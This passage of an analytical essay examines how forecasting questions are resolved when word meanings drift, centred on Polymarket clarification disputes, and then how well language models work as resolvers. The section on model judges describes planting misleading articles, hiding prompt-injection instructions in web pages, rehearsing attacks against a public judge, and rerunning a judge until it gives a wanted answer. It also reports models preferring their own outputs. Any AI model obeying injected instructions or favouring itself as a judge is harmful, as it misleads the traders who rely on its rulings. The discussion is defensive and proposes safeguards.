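A 2023 experiment by Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin suggests that learning is not the only reason meanings change. People who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human traits as more essential to being human. But the researchers asked about humanity rather than intelligence, so the result supports the AI effect only indirectly.

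Standards can also loosen. In 1950 Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. It took a couple of decades longer than he predicted, but many people now say that a chatbot is "thinking" while they wait for its answer. A resolver who followed everyday speech might therefore rule that a machine can think when nobody in 1950 would have said so.

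The debate over whether AGI has arrived shows how hard it is to detect drift in either direction. The economist Tyler Cowen called OpenAI's o3 model AGI in April 2025. Ethan Mollick preferred "jagged AGI", because the same model still failed at some easy tasks. In February 2026 four academics argued in *Nature* that AI already had human-level intelligence, and that critics demanded more of machines than of people. The next month the podcaster Lex Fridman defined AGI as an AI that could build a billion-dollar company. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told him he thought it was already here, and pointed out that the definition didn't require the company to last.

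None of this ended the argument. Metaculus forecasters still expected general AI in late 2030, though their question has its own tests, some of which have become poor measures. The two sides had never agreed on a standard for general AI, and Huang's was much looser than the one in OpenAI's charter, so the continued disagreement doesn't show that sceptics had changed their standard.

### When the site clarifies its rules

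Polymarket calls its clarifications "additional context" and says they can't change a question's fundamental intent. UMA's *What are Prediction Market Clarifications?* (2025) more frankly describes them as statements or updates to a market's resolution criteria.

A clarification can loosen a standard. When relations between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping looked too poor for a trade deal, Polymarket announced that tariff cuts by both countries would count as a deal, according to Polymarket Guide. A clarification can also tighten a standard by defining a vague term more narrowly than most traders had assumed. Polymarket Guide's *Market Clarifications* adds that Polymarket doesn't usually explain its reasoning in detail, so traders can't learn much from one case about the next.

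Nechepurenko counted 1,570 rule updates across 185,550 Polymarket questions through November 2025. The questions' creators issued 1,549 of them, which affected 1,350 questions, or about one in 137. Twelve updates came from other people, and he couldn't classify the remaining nine. Anybody can post an update to the blockchain, but voters are supposed to consider only the creator's.

He then matched the creators' clarifications to the requests for an answer that Polymarket's software sends to UMA. A dispute can produce a second request, so one clarification may match several requests. In 1,426 of the 1,711 matches (83%), the clarification came after the request and before anyone had proposed an answer.

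Polymarket's software often sends the request when a market opens, long before there is anything to report. On the newer types of contract, the median gap between the request and the first proposal was between two and nine days, and most of a market's trading can fall within it. A clarification in that gap could have come before or after the event. Nechepurenko had no record of when the events took place, so his data can't show whether Polymarket usually changes the rules after the event has happened.

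The other links give slightly stronger hints of a change in meaning. In 227 of them (13%), the clarification came after a first proposal or after a dispute had reset the question, and 51 of those came after UMA had settled the request. But people often propose answers too early, and the counts don't separate clarifications that changed the meaning from those that added harmless detail.

### The Strategy Bitcoin market

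The clearest case of a clarification that came after the event is from June 2026, so it isn't in those data. Polymarket ran a series of contracts on whether Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy), a large holder of Bitcoin, would sell any by a given date. According to Cross, in *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*, a contract would resolve yes if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin by 11:59 PM ET" on the date in the title, and no otherwise. The main sources were information from the company and blockchain data, with a consensus of credible reporting as a fallback.

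Strategy sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May, its first disclosed sale since December 2022. The sale was 0.0038% of the company's holdings, according to Galaxy (2026), a crypto investment firm that held yes shares in the May contract. Strategy disclosed the sale in a regulatory filing on 1 June, and The Block's *Michael Saylor's Strategy sells 32 bitcoin for $2.5 million* (2026) reported it at 8:09 a.m. Eastern time that day.

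The contract for 31 May was still trading, and the price of a yes share jumped from about 10 cents to about 80. Because the sale was on record, most of the 20-cent gap below the $1 payout must have reflected doubt about the ruling. A few days earlier, a trader called willo2 had noticed that Strategy had moved about $30 million in Bitcoin to an exchange, and had bought $5,000 of yes shares. After rereading the rule and the filing, he bought far more.

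At 1 p.m. Polymarket wrote on the market's page that none of the sources had confirmed a sale within the market's timeframe, and that "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Yes shares fell below one cent within seconds.

Two successive proposals to resolve the contract as no drew challenges, so the question went to UMA's token holders. On 3 June, 98.6% of the voting power backed no, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). Willo2 says he lost $500,000. Reports of the contract's trading volume range from "more than $60 million" in The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) to Galaxy's $301 million. The contracts for 30 June and 31 December resolved yes without a dispute.

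Traders on the yes side argued that the rule depended on when Strategy sold, not on when anyone found out. Strategy was the first source named in the rule, and its filing dated the sale to May. Willo2 also argued that if confirmation had to arrive by the deadline, Polymarket should have closed the market on 31 May. The other side replied that nobody could have known of a sale by the deadline, which left only the default answer, no. Galaxy accepts that someone could hold this view in good faith, but points out that the original rules didn't include it.

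The yes side had the better reading of the original wording. The list of sources limited what counted as evidence but set no date by which the evidence had to exist. Requiring confirmation by midnight would also have made the contract's last days nearly worthless to anyone betting on yes. 31 May was a Sunday, and a company could hardly be expected to report a sale made that day before midnight. A contract on whether a sale becomes public by a deadline is sensible and easier to close on time, but it differs from a contract on whether the sale happens by then.

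Traders who remembered an earlier dispute had some reason to expect a yes. In that dispute, Polymarket announced an hour before voting began that information published after the deadline could still count, according to Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket Clarification*. The rules of that market may have been different.

The lopsided vote is weak evidence of which reading was better, because Polymarket had in effect already made the ruling when it issued its clarification. Galaxy reports that UMA's voters have never overturned a Polymarket clarification. Before the vote ended, Willo2 complained that voters would have to ratify this one even if they found it ridiculous.

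Some traders suspected Polymarket of delaying the note until insiders had sold their yes shares to people buying on the news. The note came nearly five hours after the first reports, but the team may have needed the morning to decide.

Two traders, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket on 3 July for breach of contract and deceptive practices, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). They want a dollar for each of their yes shares, among other damages. If the case gets that far, the court may have to decide whether the note explained the contract or replaced it.

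### A different resolver

Even if a question's wording stays the same, different people may apply it later. Domer, a professional trader whom Cross quotes, says that UMA.rocks has replaced people at Risk Labs as the most influential voter in Polymarket disputes. The procedure may also change. Polymarket and Risk Labs had planned to improve or replace the token vote, but Eigen Labs, their partner on the project, says the work is on pause. Someone who buys shares today in a contract that runs to 2028 can't be sure who will rule on it or by what procedure.

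Forecasters can allow for this in *q*, the share of borderline cases that resolve yes. Suppose the present judge would say yes to 80% of them and the likely successor to 20%, and there is a 40% chance of a handover before the ruling. Then

*q* = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

In the earlier example, where a clear yes and a borderline case each have a 30% chance, the possibility that a new judge takes over lowers the right forecast from 54% to about 47%. A judge who stays can also come to interpret the question differently.

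### Whose meaning, and on what date?

The main reason to fix a question's meaning on the day it opens is fairness to forecasters, who answered the wording as they understood it then. A forecaster in 2015 could study AI research but couldn't study how people would use words in 2025. If the meaning can change, a good score may reflect luck about language. Fixing the meaning also stops a resolver who wants a particular answer from picking a recent usage that supports it.

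Courts face the same problem with old laws. In *New Prime v. Oliveira* (2019), the US Supreme Court interpreted the phrase "contracts of employment" in a statute from 1925. Today the phrase suggests a contract between an employer and an employee. The court found that in 1925 it covered any agreement to do work, including work by independent contractors, and applied the older meaning.

A term can keep its meaning while the person or thing it refers to changes. If a question from 2015 asks whether a computer will beat the world chess champion, "world champion" means what it meant in 2015, but the computer has to beat whoever holds the title on the day of the match. Some apparent drift in meaning is only a change of this kind, which forecasters should expect.

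The strongest argument for reading words as they are understood at resolution is that people sometimes learn later what their words referred to all along. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used gold as an example. Archimedes had cruder tests than a modern chemist, so he might have accepted a metal as gold that we would reject, yet Putnam thought that the metal wasn't gold in Archimedes' time either. On this view, chemists with better tests corrected a mistake without changing what "gold" meant. If "intelligent" works the same way, Hofstadter's later opinion about chess is a better guide to his old question than his earlier opinion. But it may not, because researchers haven't agreed on what makes something intelligent the way chemists agreed on what makes something gold.

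A ruling based on a term's current meaning may also surprise fewer people than one based on an older meaning. Most people who look at a forecast in 2025 want to know about the world in 2025 and will read the question according to current usage. Many of the forecasters will have joined late and read it the same way.

### A Turing test question from 2015

Suppose a site asked in 2015, "Will a computer program pass the Turing test by the end of 2025?" without further criteria.

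A resolver who wants to use the 2015 meaning of "Turing test" has several versions to choose from. In his 1950 paper, Turing predicted that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. The Loebner Prize allowed longer conversations. A 2002 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor required two-hour interviews.

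The date of the question is a useful clue to what the asker meant. In June 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled a third of its judges in five-minute conversations, and the organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test. Critics objected that the pass mark was too low and that judges would forgive a foreign child for odd answers. Someone who still asked the question in 2015 presumably didn't accept that the chatbot had passed.

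In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, reported a stricter comparison. Their judges talked to a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was human. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to act like a young person who knew internet culture well, and 36% of the time when it wasn't. Even the lower figure meets Turing's prediction, since it means the judges were right only 64% of the time. But it is barely better than Goostman's third, and the higher figure depends on a persona, which was one of the complaints about Goostman.

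On balance, the question should resolve yes under the 2015 meaning. The program did much better than chance in a direct comparison with real people, and few readers in 2015 would have assumed that the test had to last two hours. This is still a judgment call, so using the 2015 meaning leaves less to dispute but doesn't settle the question.

The current meaning is less helpful. By 2025, some people casually said that chatbots had passed the Turing test years before, while others insisted that passing required long conversations with expert judges trying to expose the machine. A resolver could reach either answer by choosing which group to listen to, and a forecaster in 2015 could not have foreseen either group.

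The judges also change over time. A typical questioner in 2015 had never talked to a good chatbot and would probably have been easier to fool than one in 2025. The test has become harder because people have learned, but "average questioner" still means the same thing. The resolver should therefore accept average people from 2025, just as they would accept the current champion for a question about beating the world chess champion.

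So the better default is to keep the meaning a question had when it opened and apply it to the facts at resolution. A question writer who wants the standard to change over time can say so, for example with "by the standards that publishers apply at the time".

### Remedies

With a *dated definition*, the question's author writes down what the vague term means on the opening day and keeps a copy of any source the definition relies on, because web pages change. Nechepurenko found 194,124 web links in the rules of Polymarket's questions, but generally nobody had saved what the pages contained at the time. The risk is that a dated definition precisely describes the wrong thing, as a 2015 definition of "general AI" might have.

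*Example cases* avoid some of that risk, because the judge rules on them at launch without defining the term. To guard against the AI effect, at least one should be a result that seems astonishing at launch but may seem routine later. A judge who has written that such a result would count will find it awkward to say later that it was never impressive.

A *public log of changes* makes quiet edits visible. Nechepurenko recommends recording the original rule, each official update, and exactly where each update falls in the order of proposals and disputes. The log should also include a policy, stating whether an update applies only from then on or also explains the earlier text. A site that awards points could score forecasts made before a change separately from those made after it. A market can't easily do that, because shares bought before and after the change are identical, so it would be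 fairer to close the old contract and open a new one.

A log wouldn't have helped the Strategy traders, because they could all see the note. Galaxy wants sites to lock their criteria at listing and to label every market by whether it depends on an event or on confirmation of that event. The label is a good idea because it would have settled the Strategy dispute. A complete lock goes too far for vague questions, which nearly always need some explanation later. A reasonable compromise would be to allow clarifications until evidence about the outcome appears, and then let the resolver settle any remaining doubt.

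*Binding precedent* makes rulings more predictable if forecasters can find the earlier cases. On Polymarket they often can't because, according to Galaxy, the precedents sit in community archives and Discord threads that most traders have never seen. Regular traders can therefore profit from knowing them, as some may have done with the earlier ruling on Zelensky's clothes. A precedent should bind only if the site published it, with reasons, before the question opened. Even then, it can make later rulings repeat a mistake, and a ruling about one model in 2026 may not fit the models of 2030 well.

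An *early check* looks for criteria that no longer work. Perhaps a third of the way through a question's life, someone checks whether the named tests still exist, the sources still publish and both answers remain possible. A check in the early 2020s, for example, would have shown that the Loebner Prize was no longer running. A change to the criteria is much easier to trust while the outcome is uncertain, because few people can tell whom it will help.

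*Splitting the question into several thresholds* deals with drift by letting people change their minds about the standard without changing any ruling. It requires a measurable quantity, and it spreads the same forecasters over more questions.

### The translation question over two years

Suppose the translation question opened at the start of 2026. By December 2027 many professionals might be drafting with AI, and "a professional literary translator" could then mean someone who corrects a machine's work. The question writer would have to state in a dated definition whether such people count. A writer who wants to measure progress in AI should compare it with translators who work unaided, but one who wants to advise publishers should compare it with whoever publishers can hire in 2027.

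The judge could have ruled at launch that an AI preferred by 110 readers to 90 would still fail if it made twice as many serious errors as the professional. That ruling would settle the invented study, where the AI did slightly worse with readers than in that example and made three times as many serious errors as the professional. If the site noticed at an early check that nobody planned to test a whole novel, it could announce that excerpts would count. If it announced this after the study appeared, it would seem to be favouring the yes side.

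With separate thresholds, the site would ask several smaller questions about the study. The forecasts here are invented too.

| Question about the AI and an average professional | Forecast at launch | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Readers choose the AI in at least 45% of passages | 75% | Yes |
| Readers choose the AI in at least 50% | 55% | Yes |
| Readers choose the AI in at least 55% | 30% | No |
| The AI makes serious errors at most four times as often | 65% | Yes |
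| The AI makes serious errors at most one and a half times as often | 35% | No |
| The AI makes serious errors no more often | 25% | No |

If people become more demanding during 2027, they can look at a lower row in either group without changing any forecaster's score. But the rows don't give the chance that the AI passes two tests together. If the forecasts are 55% for reader preference and 25% for errors, the chance that it passes both could be anything from zero to 25%. A publisher who cares about both needs a separate question on whether the AI will pass both tests.

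## Language models as judges

If a question stays open for two years, its judge may leave before it is resolved or start to interpret the wording differently. A language model can avoid both problems if somebody saves a copy of it, with its instructions, on the day the question opens. Using a model is also very cheap. Kota puts the cost of a bot that suggests answers for UMA at about half a cent per question, while arbitration cost $14,000 in the earlier example.

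### From criteria to ruling

A program gives the model the question and its resolution criteria. The model searches the web, compares what it finds with the criteria, and returns an answer with its reasons and often a confidence score. If confidence is low, or if several models return different answers, the program can pass the case to a person.

Whoever writes the prompt, the instructions to the model, makes some of the hardest choices in advance. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) told their models to be "extremely literal" about the criteria and to list every search they had made. The models also had to write an argument that would convince someone who had just lost money on the question, then point out its weakest steps. Telling a model to be literal puts the question's wording ahead of its purpose.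 A model that followed this instruction would have ruled no on the North Korean missile contract, as Tradesports did.

### Matching UMA's rulings

In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested five models on 259 Polymarket markets that resolved after a dispute. Each model ruled on each market three times, and its majority answer counted.

| Model | Matched the final ruling | Gave the same answer all three times |
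|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

The top three models scored too close together to rank on 259 markets. GPT-4o Search Preview repeated its own answers far more often than GPT-4o but matched fewer rulings, so a more consistent model isn't necessarily more accurate.

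The rulings were already public on Polymarket's page for each market, and some may have appeared in the models' search results. Wen and colleagues told the models to use only information from before each ruling, but they describe no filter to enforce this and no check of what the models read. A model that would match 80% of rulings by weighing the evidence would match 90% if it found and copied the published ruling in half the cases.

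Many of the 259 markets may also have been easy. The typical record that Wen and colleagues give (proposed, disputed, proposed, resolved) shows only one challenge. Polymarket requires two before a vote, so some of these "UMA rulings" probably never went to a vote. Many of the rulings that did may only have established that somebody had proposed an answer too early. The outcome of such a market is often obvious by the time a model searches for it.

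Even without leaks, a model can agree with past rulings and still be wrong. If UMA's voters were wrong in 8% of disputes, a perfect judge would score 92%, and a judge that copied all their mistakes would score 100%. A model that correctly said Ukraine had not yet agreed to the minerals deal would lose a point, because the voters ruled that it had. In the market on Zelensky's suit, a match would show only that the model and the voters agreed on what counts as a suit.

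The models were poor at predicting which markets would be disputed. Given the rules of 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones, the best model classified 57% correctly, barely better than guessing. Wen and colleagues infer that wording isn't decisive, but Mahrous and Di Pietro found links between wording and disputes in a far larger sample, so the models may have missed them.

### A check by a human expert

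Bosse and colleagues measured accuracy more directly. Their system drafted 14,073 questions about events in late 2025 and kept 1,499. Separate AI checkers had to give each question the top rating for quality, clarity and ease of automatic resolution. In January 2026, three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro ruled on every question. They disagreed on 131, which an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 then decided.

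An expert forecaster then carefully resolved 100 randomly chosen questions and found four mistakes: one wrong yes, one wrong no, and two answers to questions that the system should have annulled. Starting from the assumption that every error rate is equally likely, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of (4 + 1) / (100 + 2), or 4.9%, with a plausible range from 1.6% to 9.8%, which gives their figure of about 95% accuracy. About 71% of the questions resolved no, so a program that always said no would have scored around 70%.

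Using language models as judges saves a lot of labour. Resolving a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, or about 325 hours for the full set.

The system was weakest at annulling questions. The expert would have annulled 3 of the 100 questions, which suggests about 45 in the full set, but the system annulled only 5. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. Bosse and colleagues found that these agents tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. It is worrying to use a judge that almost never annuls questions when the questions are vague.

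The agents also had trouble establishing that something had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organisations linked to Venezuela to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they relied on ordinary search results when they needed to search a database. Questions about AI capabilities often have the same form, since a judge may have to establish that nobody has demonstrated the ability before answering no.

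### Three models, with and without a debate

Kota tested whether several models judge better than one, using 1,189 yes-or-no questions from 703 Kalshi markets. All of them closed in May 2025 or later, which makes it less likely that the models had learned the answers in training. A search engine collected up to ten sources per question, and a filter excluded anything published more than a day after the resolution date. This prevents leaks more reliably than an instruction in a prompt, though the sources could still include a report of Kalshi's ruling published on the last day the filter allows.

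Three models received the same sources: DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model, which Kota calls GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables. Each had to answer yes or no.

| Method | Matched Kalshi's ruling |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.42% |
| Majority vote of the three | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Debate followed by a vote | 76.11% |

The weighted vote beat the best single model by only about 12 questions, which could be luck. If the three models had made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. But Llama was also wrong on 77% of the questions DeepSeek got wrong. The models all read the same sources, so a fact missing from those sources misled them all.

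In the debate, each model saw the others' answers and reasons and could change its own answer. The debate version got about 80 more questions wrong than the simple majority vote. The figures don't support Kota's explanation that confident models talked others out of correct answers, because the models made only 88 changes, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. When all three models agreed from the start, they were right 80% of the time in the debate version and 88% in the voting version, although this first step was supposed to be identical. Something else must have differed between the two versions, so the experiment doesn't show that debating does harm.

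The most useful result concerns which cases to send to people.

| Answers from the three models | Questions | Matched Kalshi's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, with high average confidence | 563 | 97.87% |
| Unanimous, with lower confidence | 415 | 75.42% |
| Split two to one | 211 | 57.82% |

Kota suggests settling the first group automatically and sending the other 626 questions, just over half, to human arbitrators. Sending only the questions on which the three models disagreed would have missed 114 of the majority vote's 203 mistakes. Taking confidence into account as well would have sent all but 12 of those 114 to a person.

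Accuracy also varied by subject, from 93% on sport to 58% on companies. The set had only ten questions about science and technology, and the models got six right. Many questions about AI capabilities would fall under companies or science and technology.

### What a high score hides

All the models in these studies came out before 2026. Newer ones would probably misread fewer articles and miss fewer facts, but that would not tell us much about how well they judge borderline cases, in which people already agree on the facts.

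Suppose 95 of every 100 questions are clear and a model gets 98% of those right. Its overall accuracy will be about 98% if it judges the five borderline questions as a careful reader would, and about 93% if it gets all five wrong. A model with a reported accuracy of 95% or 96% could therefore be guessing at random on every vague question. The accuracy reported in the study by Bosse and colleagues is even weaker evidence of how well a model judges vague questions, because their checkers had removed questions that looked unclear.

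Researchers could run a better test by collecting borderline cases and having a human panel rule on each one, with reasons, before any model did. They could then compare the model's answers with the panel's split. If the panel split 3–2 for yes, an answer of 60% or a referral to a human should earn the model more credit than a confident yes.

### A judge fixed at launch

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argues for a fixed judge in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. When a market opens, its creator would record the exact model version, the prompt and the permitted sources on a blockchain. Traders could inspect them before betting, and nobody could change them afterwards. Hall argues that such a judge has no bets or tokens and can't be bribed. It will make mistakes, but traders who know its tendencies can allow for them.

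Using a fixed version of the model limits how much its interpretation of terms changes over time. A model learns the meaning of "professional translator" from its training text, so a copy saved in 2026 preserves the usage of that time. But at resolution the model also processes articles from 2027, and their usage may affect its interpretation, so the prompt still needs a dated definition.

Hall's point about bribery is true of the model but not of the people who choose the sources, run the prompt and report the answer. Mavrou, in *How the Creator Economy and AI Could Reshape Prediction Markets*, notes the possible objection that AI judges only move governance problems into the model's design, its training data and the selection of evidence.

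### Planted evidence

Someone who can't bribe a language model can still try to mislead it. Hall concedes that planting a story in a small outlet might work, and recommends relying on several independent sources. An attacker can also hide instructions in a web page for the model to give a particular answer, which is called *prompt injection*. A human judge would probably never see those instructions and would have no reason to obey them.

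Adding more models helps little if they all receive the same pages. Kota raises this danger but does not test it. A false article that convinced two models out of three would produce a split and send the question to a person, but one that convinced all three could resolve the question without human review.

A developer that publishes only its most flattering study doesn't need to plant anything false, because the judge can't find the others.

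One defence is to save all the pages the model read and publish them several days before the ruling becomes final. The losing side then has time to look for fakes and omissions, as it would in arbitration.

### Rehearsals and repeated runs

If the judge is a publicly available model, anyone can test it before the real ruling. This is very useful to honest forecasters, who normally have to guess *q*. They can give the model a hundred invented study results, more than any human judge would answer, and see where its rulings change.

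An attacker can do the same. At half a cent per run, testing 1,000 versions of a misleading article would cost $5, and the attacker would publish only the version that worked best.

Rulings also vary with chance and with the prompt. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, two agents with identical prompts disagreed on 70 of the 1,499 questions, even though the questions had passed a check for clarity. A third agent with a different prompt disagreed with one of them on 100 questions and with the other on 102. So the new prompt added about 30 disagreements to the 70 that arose by chance.

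Chainlink, which builds oracle networks, reports similar sensitivity in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*. It tested GPT-4o on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes. The model got 89.3% right overall, 99.7% in sport and 84.3% in politics, and it did better when the system first rewrote the questions with explicit dates.

Whoever runs the judge can exploit random variation in its answers. Suppose a model returns yes on a borderline question in 30% of runs. Someone who wants a yes can run it five times, with an 83% chance of getting at least one, and report only that answer. The rules should therefore fix the number of runs and use the majority answer. With 101 runs, this model would almost never produce a majority for yes.

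### When the model is gone

AI companies regularly withdraw older models, so a model named as judge when a question opens in January 2026 may no longer be available when it resolves in December 2027. The criteria can name a successor, such as the same company's best model on that date, but forecasters then have to predict the rulings of a system that doesn't exist yet.

Saving a copy of an open model, which anyone can download, solves this and lets others check the ruling. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets*, a reply to Hall, argues that AI judges will help only if others can reproduce their decisions. But by the time the question resolves, the saved model may be worse at weighing evidence than anything else available, and it would need a search tool that still works. Naming a human substitute is simpler for a question that runs for several years.

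### When an AI rules on AI

A question about AI capabilities may require a model to judge its own work. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could recognise their own writing more often than expected by chance. They linked this to *self-preference*, where a model scores its own text above text that people consider equally good. When they trained models to recognise their own writing better, the preference grew stronger.

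Some self-preference is justified, because a strong model's answers are often better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues separated justified from unjustified self-preference by using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks with known answers. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, mostly with good reason. But when their own answer was wrong, they were also more likely than weaker models to prefer it to a correct one. Making the judge reason at length before deciding reduced this bias.

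Literary translation has no answer key, so researchers can't separate fair preference from bias in the same way. The risk of bias is greatest if the judge reads the translations and picks the better one, and much smaller if it only applies the criteria to human readers' choices and a count of errors.

A model might also favour its developer, for example by trusting the company's announcements more than a competitor's. The question's author can test for this at launch by giving the judge invented results, then swapping the companies' names. If the rulings change, the author should find another judge. A judge from a company with no system under test would be safer, but a question about "an AI system" could involve nearly every company that makes a capable judge.

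### Model judges already in use

Delphi, a blockchain market platform that the company Gensyn launched in April 2026, uses language models to settle all its markets. Gensyn's backers include a16z crypto, which published Hall's proposal, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*.

A market's creator chooses the model and writes the prompt before trading starts. According to Gensyn's *Settling a Market*, the instructions for Delphi's test version, the creator has 24 hours after the market closes to run the prompt, paste in the model's output and select the outcome it indicates. If the creator misses the deadline, traders get refunds.

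Creators can pick a hosted model that searches the web, but nobody else can rerun it and be sure of getting the same output. They can instead pick an open model that runs in Gensyn's software and produces a receipt, which anyone can check by repeating the computation. The open model has no internet access, so the creator has to supply the evidence. Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* gives the example of a market on whether oil will exceed $120 a barrel. The model outputs "no" when the creator enters the true price of $107, but if the creator enters a false price, the receipt will still confirm that the model processed it correctly.

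This leaves the creator with a lot of power and a reason to misuse it. According to Gensyn's *Building Delphi*, creators keep a position in their own markets, and the contracts let anyone with a digital wallet trade. A dishonest creator could rerun a hosted model until it gave the profitable answer, or feed selected evidence to an open one. Traders can read the prompt and output afterwards, but the instructions don't describe any way to appeal, and Gensyn can't rewrite a market once it is live. Gensyn learned from its test version that a vague prompt was the easiest way to get a wrong settlement, and now gives creators templates.

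GenLayer, a blockchain system for contracts that rely on language models, is designed to allow appeals. One of the computers that run the network proposes a result, and others check it and vote. Anyone can then appeal within a set period to a larger group of these computers, much as on Kleros.

UMA uses a model only as an adviser. UMA reports that since March 2025 its Optimistic Truth Bot has looked for evidence on Polymarket questions and posted a recommendation of yes, no, 50–50 or "too early" on the social network X. Kota puts the bot's accuracy at about 90% in one place and 78% in another, and reports that the bot checks its answers against Polymarket's live prices. This check may catch blunders, but the price on a vague question partly reflects how traders expect UMA to rule.

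### A model judge and the translation question

With only the headline to go on, a model would have to choose between the readers' preference for the AI, 104 to 96, and its nine serious errors. It might well answer no, because no source states that an AI has become as good as a professional translator. All three models made a similar error on one of Kota's questions, which was whether a budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. They found figures above that amount but wrongly answered no, because no source stated that the bill had become law. If the search on translation returned an article headlined "Readers prefer AI translations", though, the same model could answer yes. Three models might disagree, and the program would then pass the case to a person who faced the same choice.

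The question's author could learn most of this at launch by testing the judge on invented studies. In each study, readers would slightly prefer the AI's work, and the AI would make 3, 4, 6 or 9 serious errors to the professional's 3. The author could give the judge each study 101 times and publish the results, all in one afternoon. If the judge nearly always said yes at 4 errors and no at 6, forecasters would know to expect a no at 9. If its answers to the same study changed from run to run, the author could appoint a human judge before anyone had forecast.
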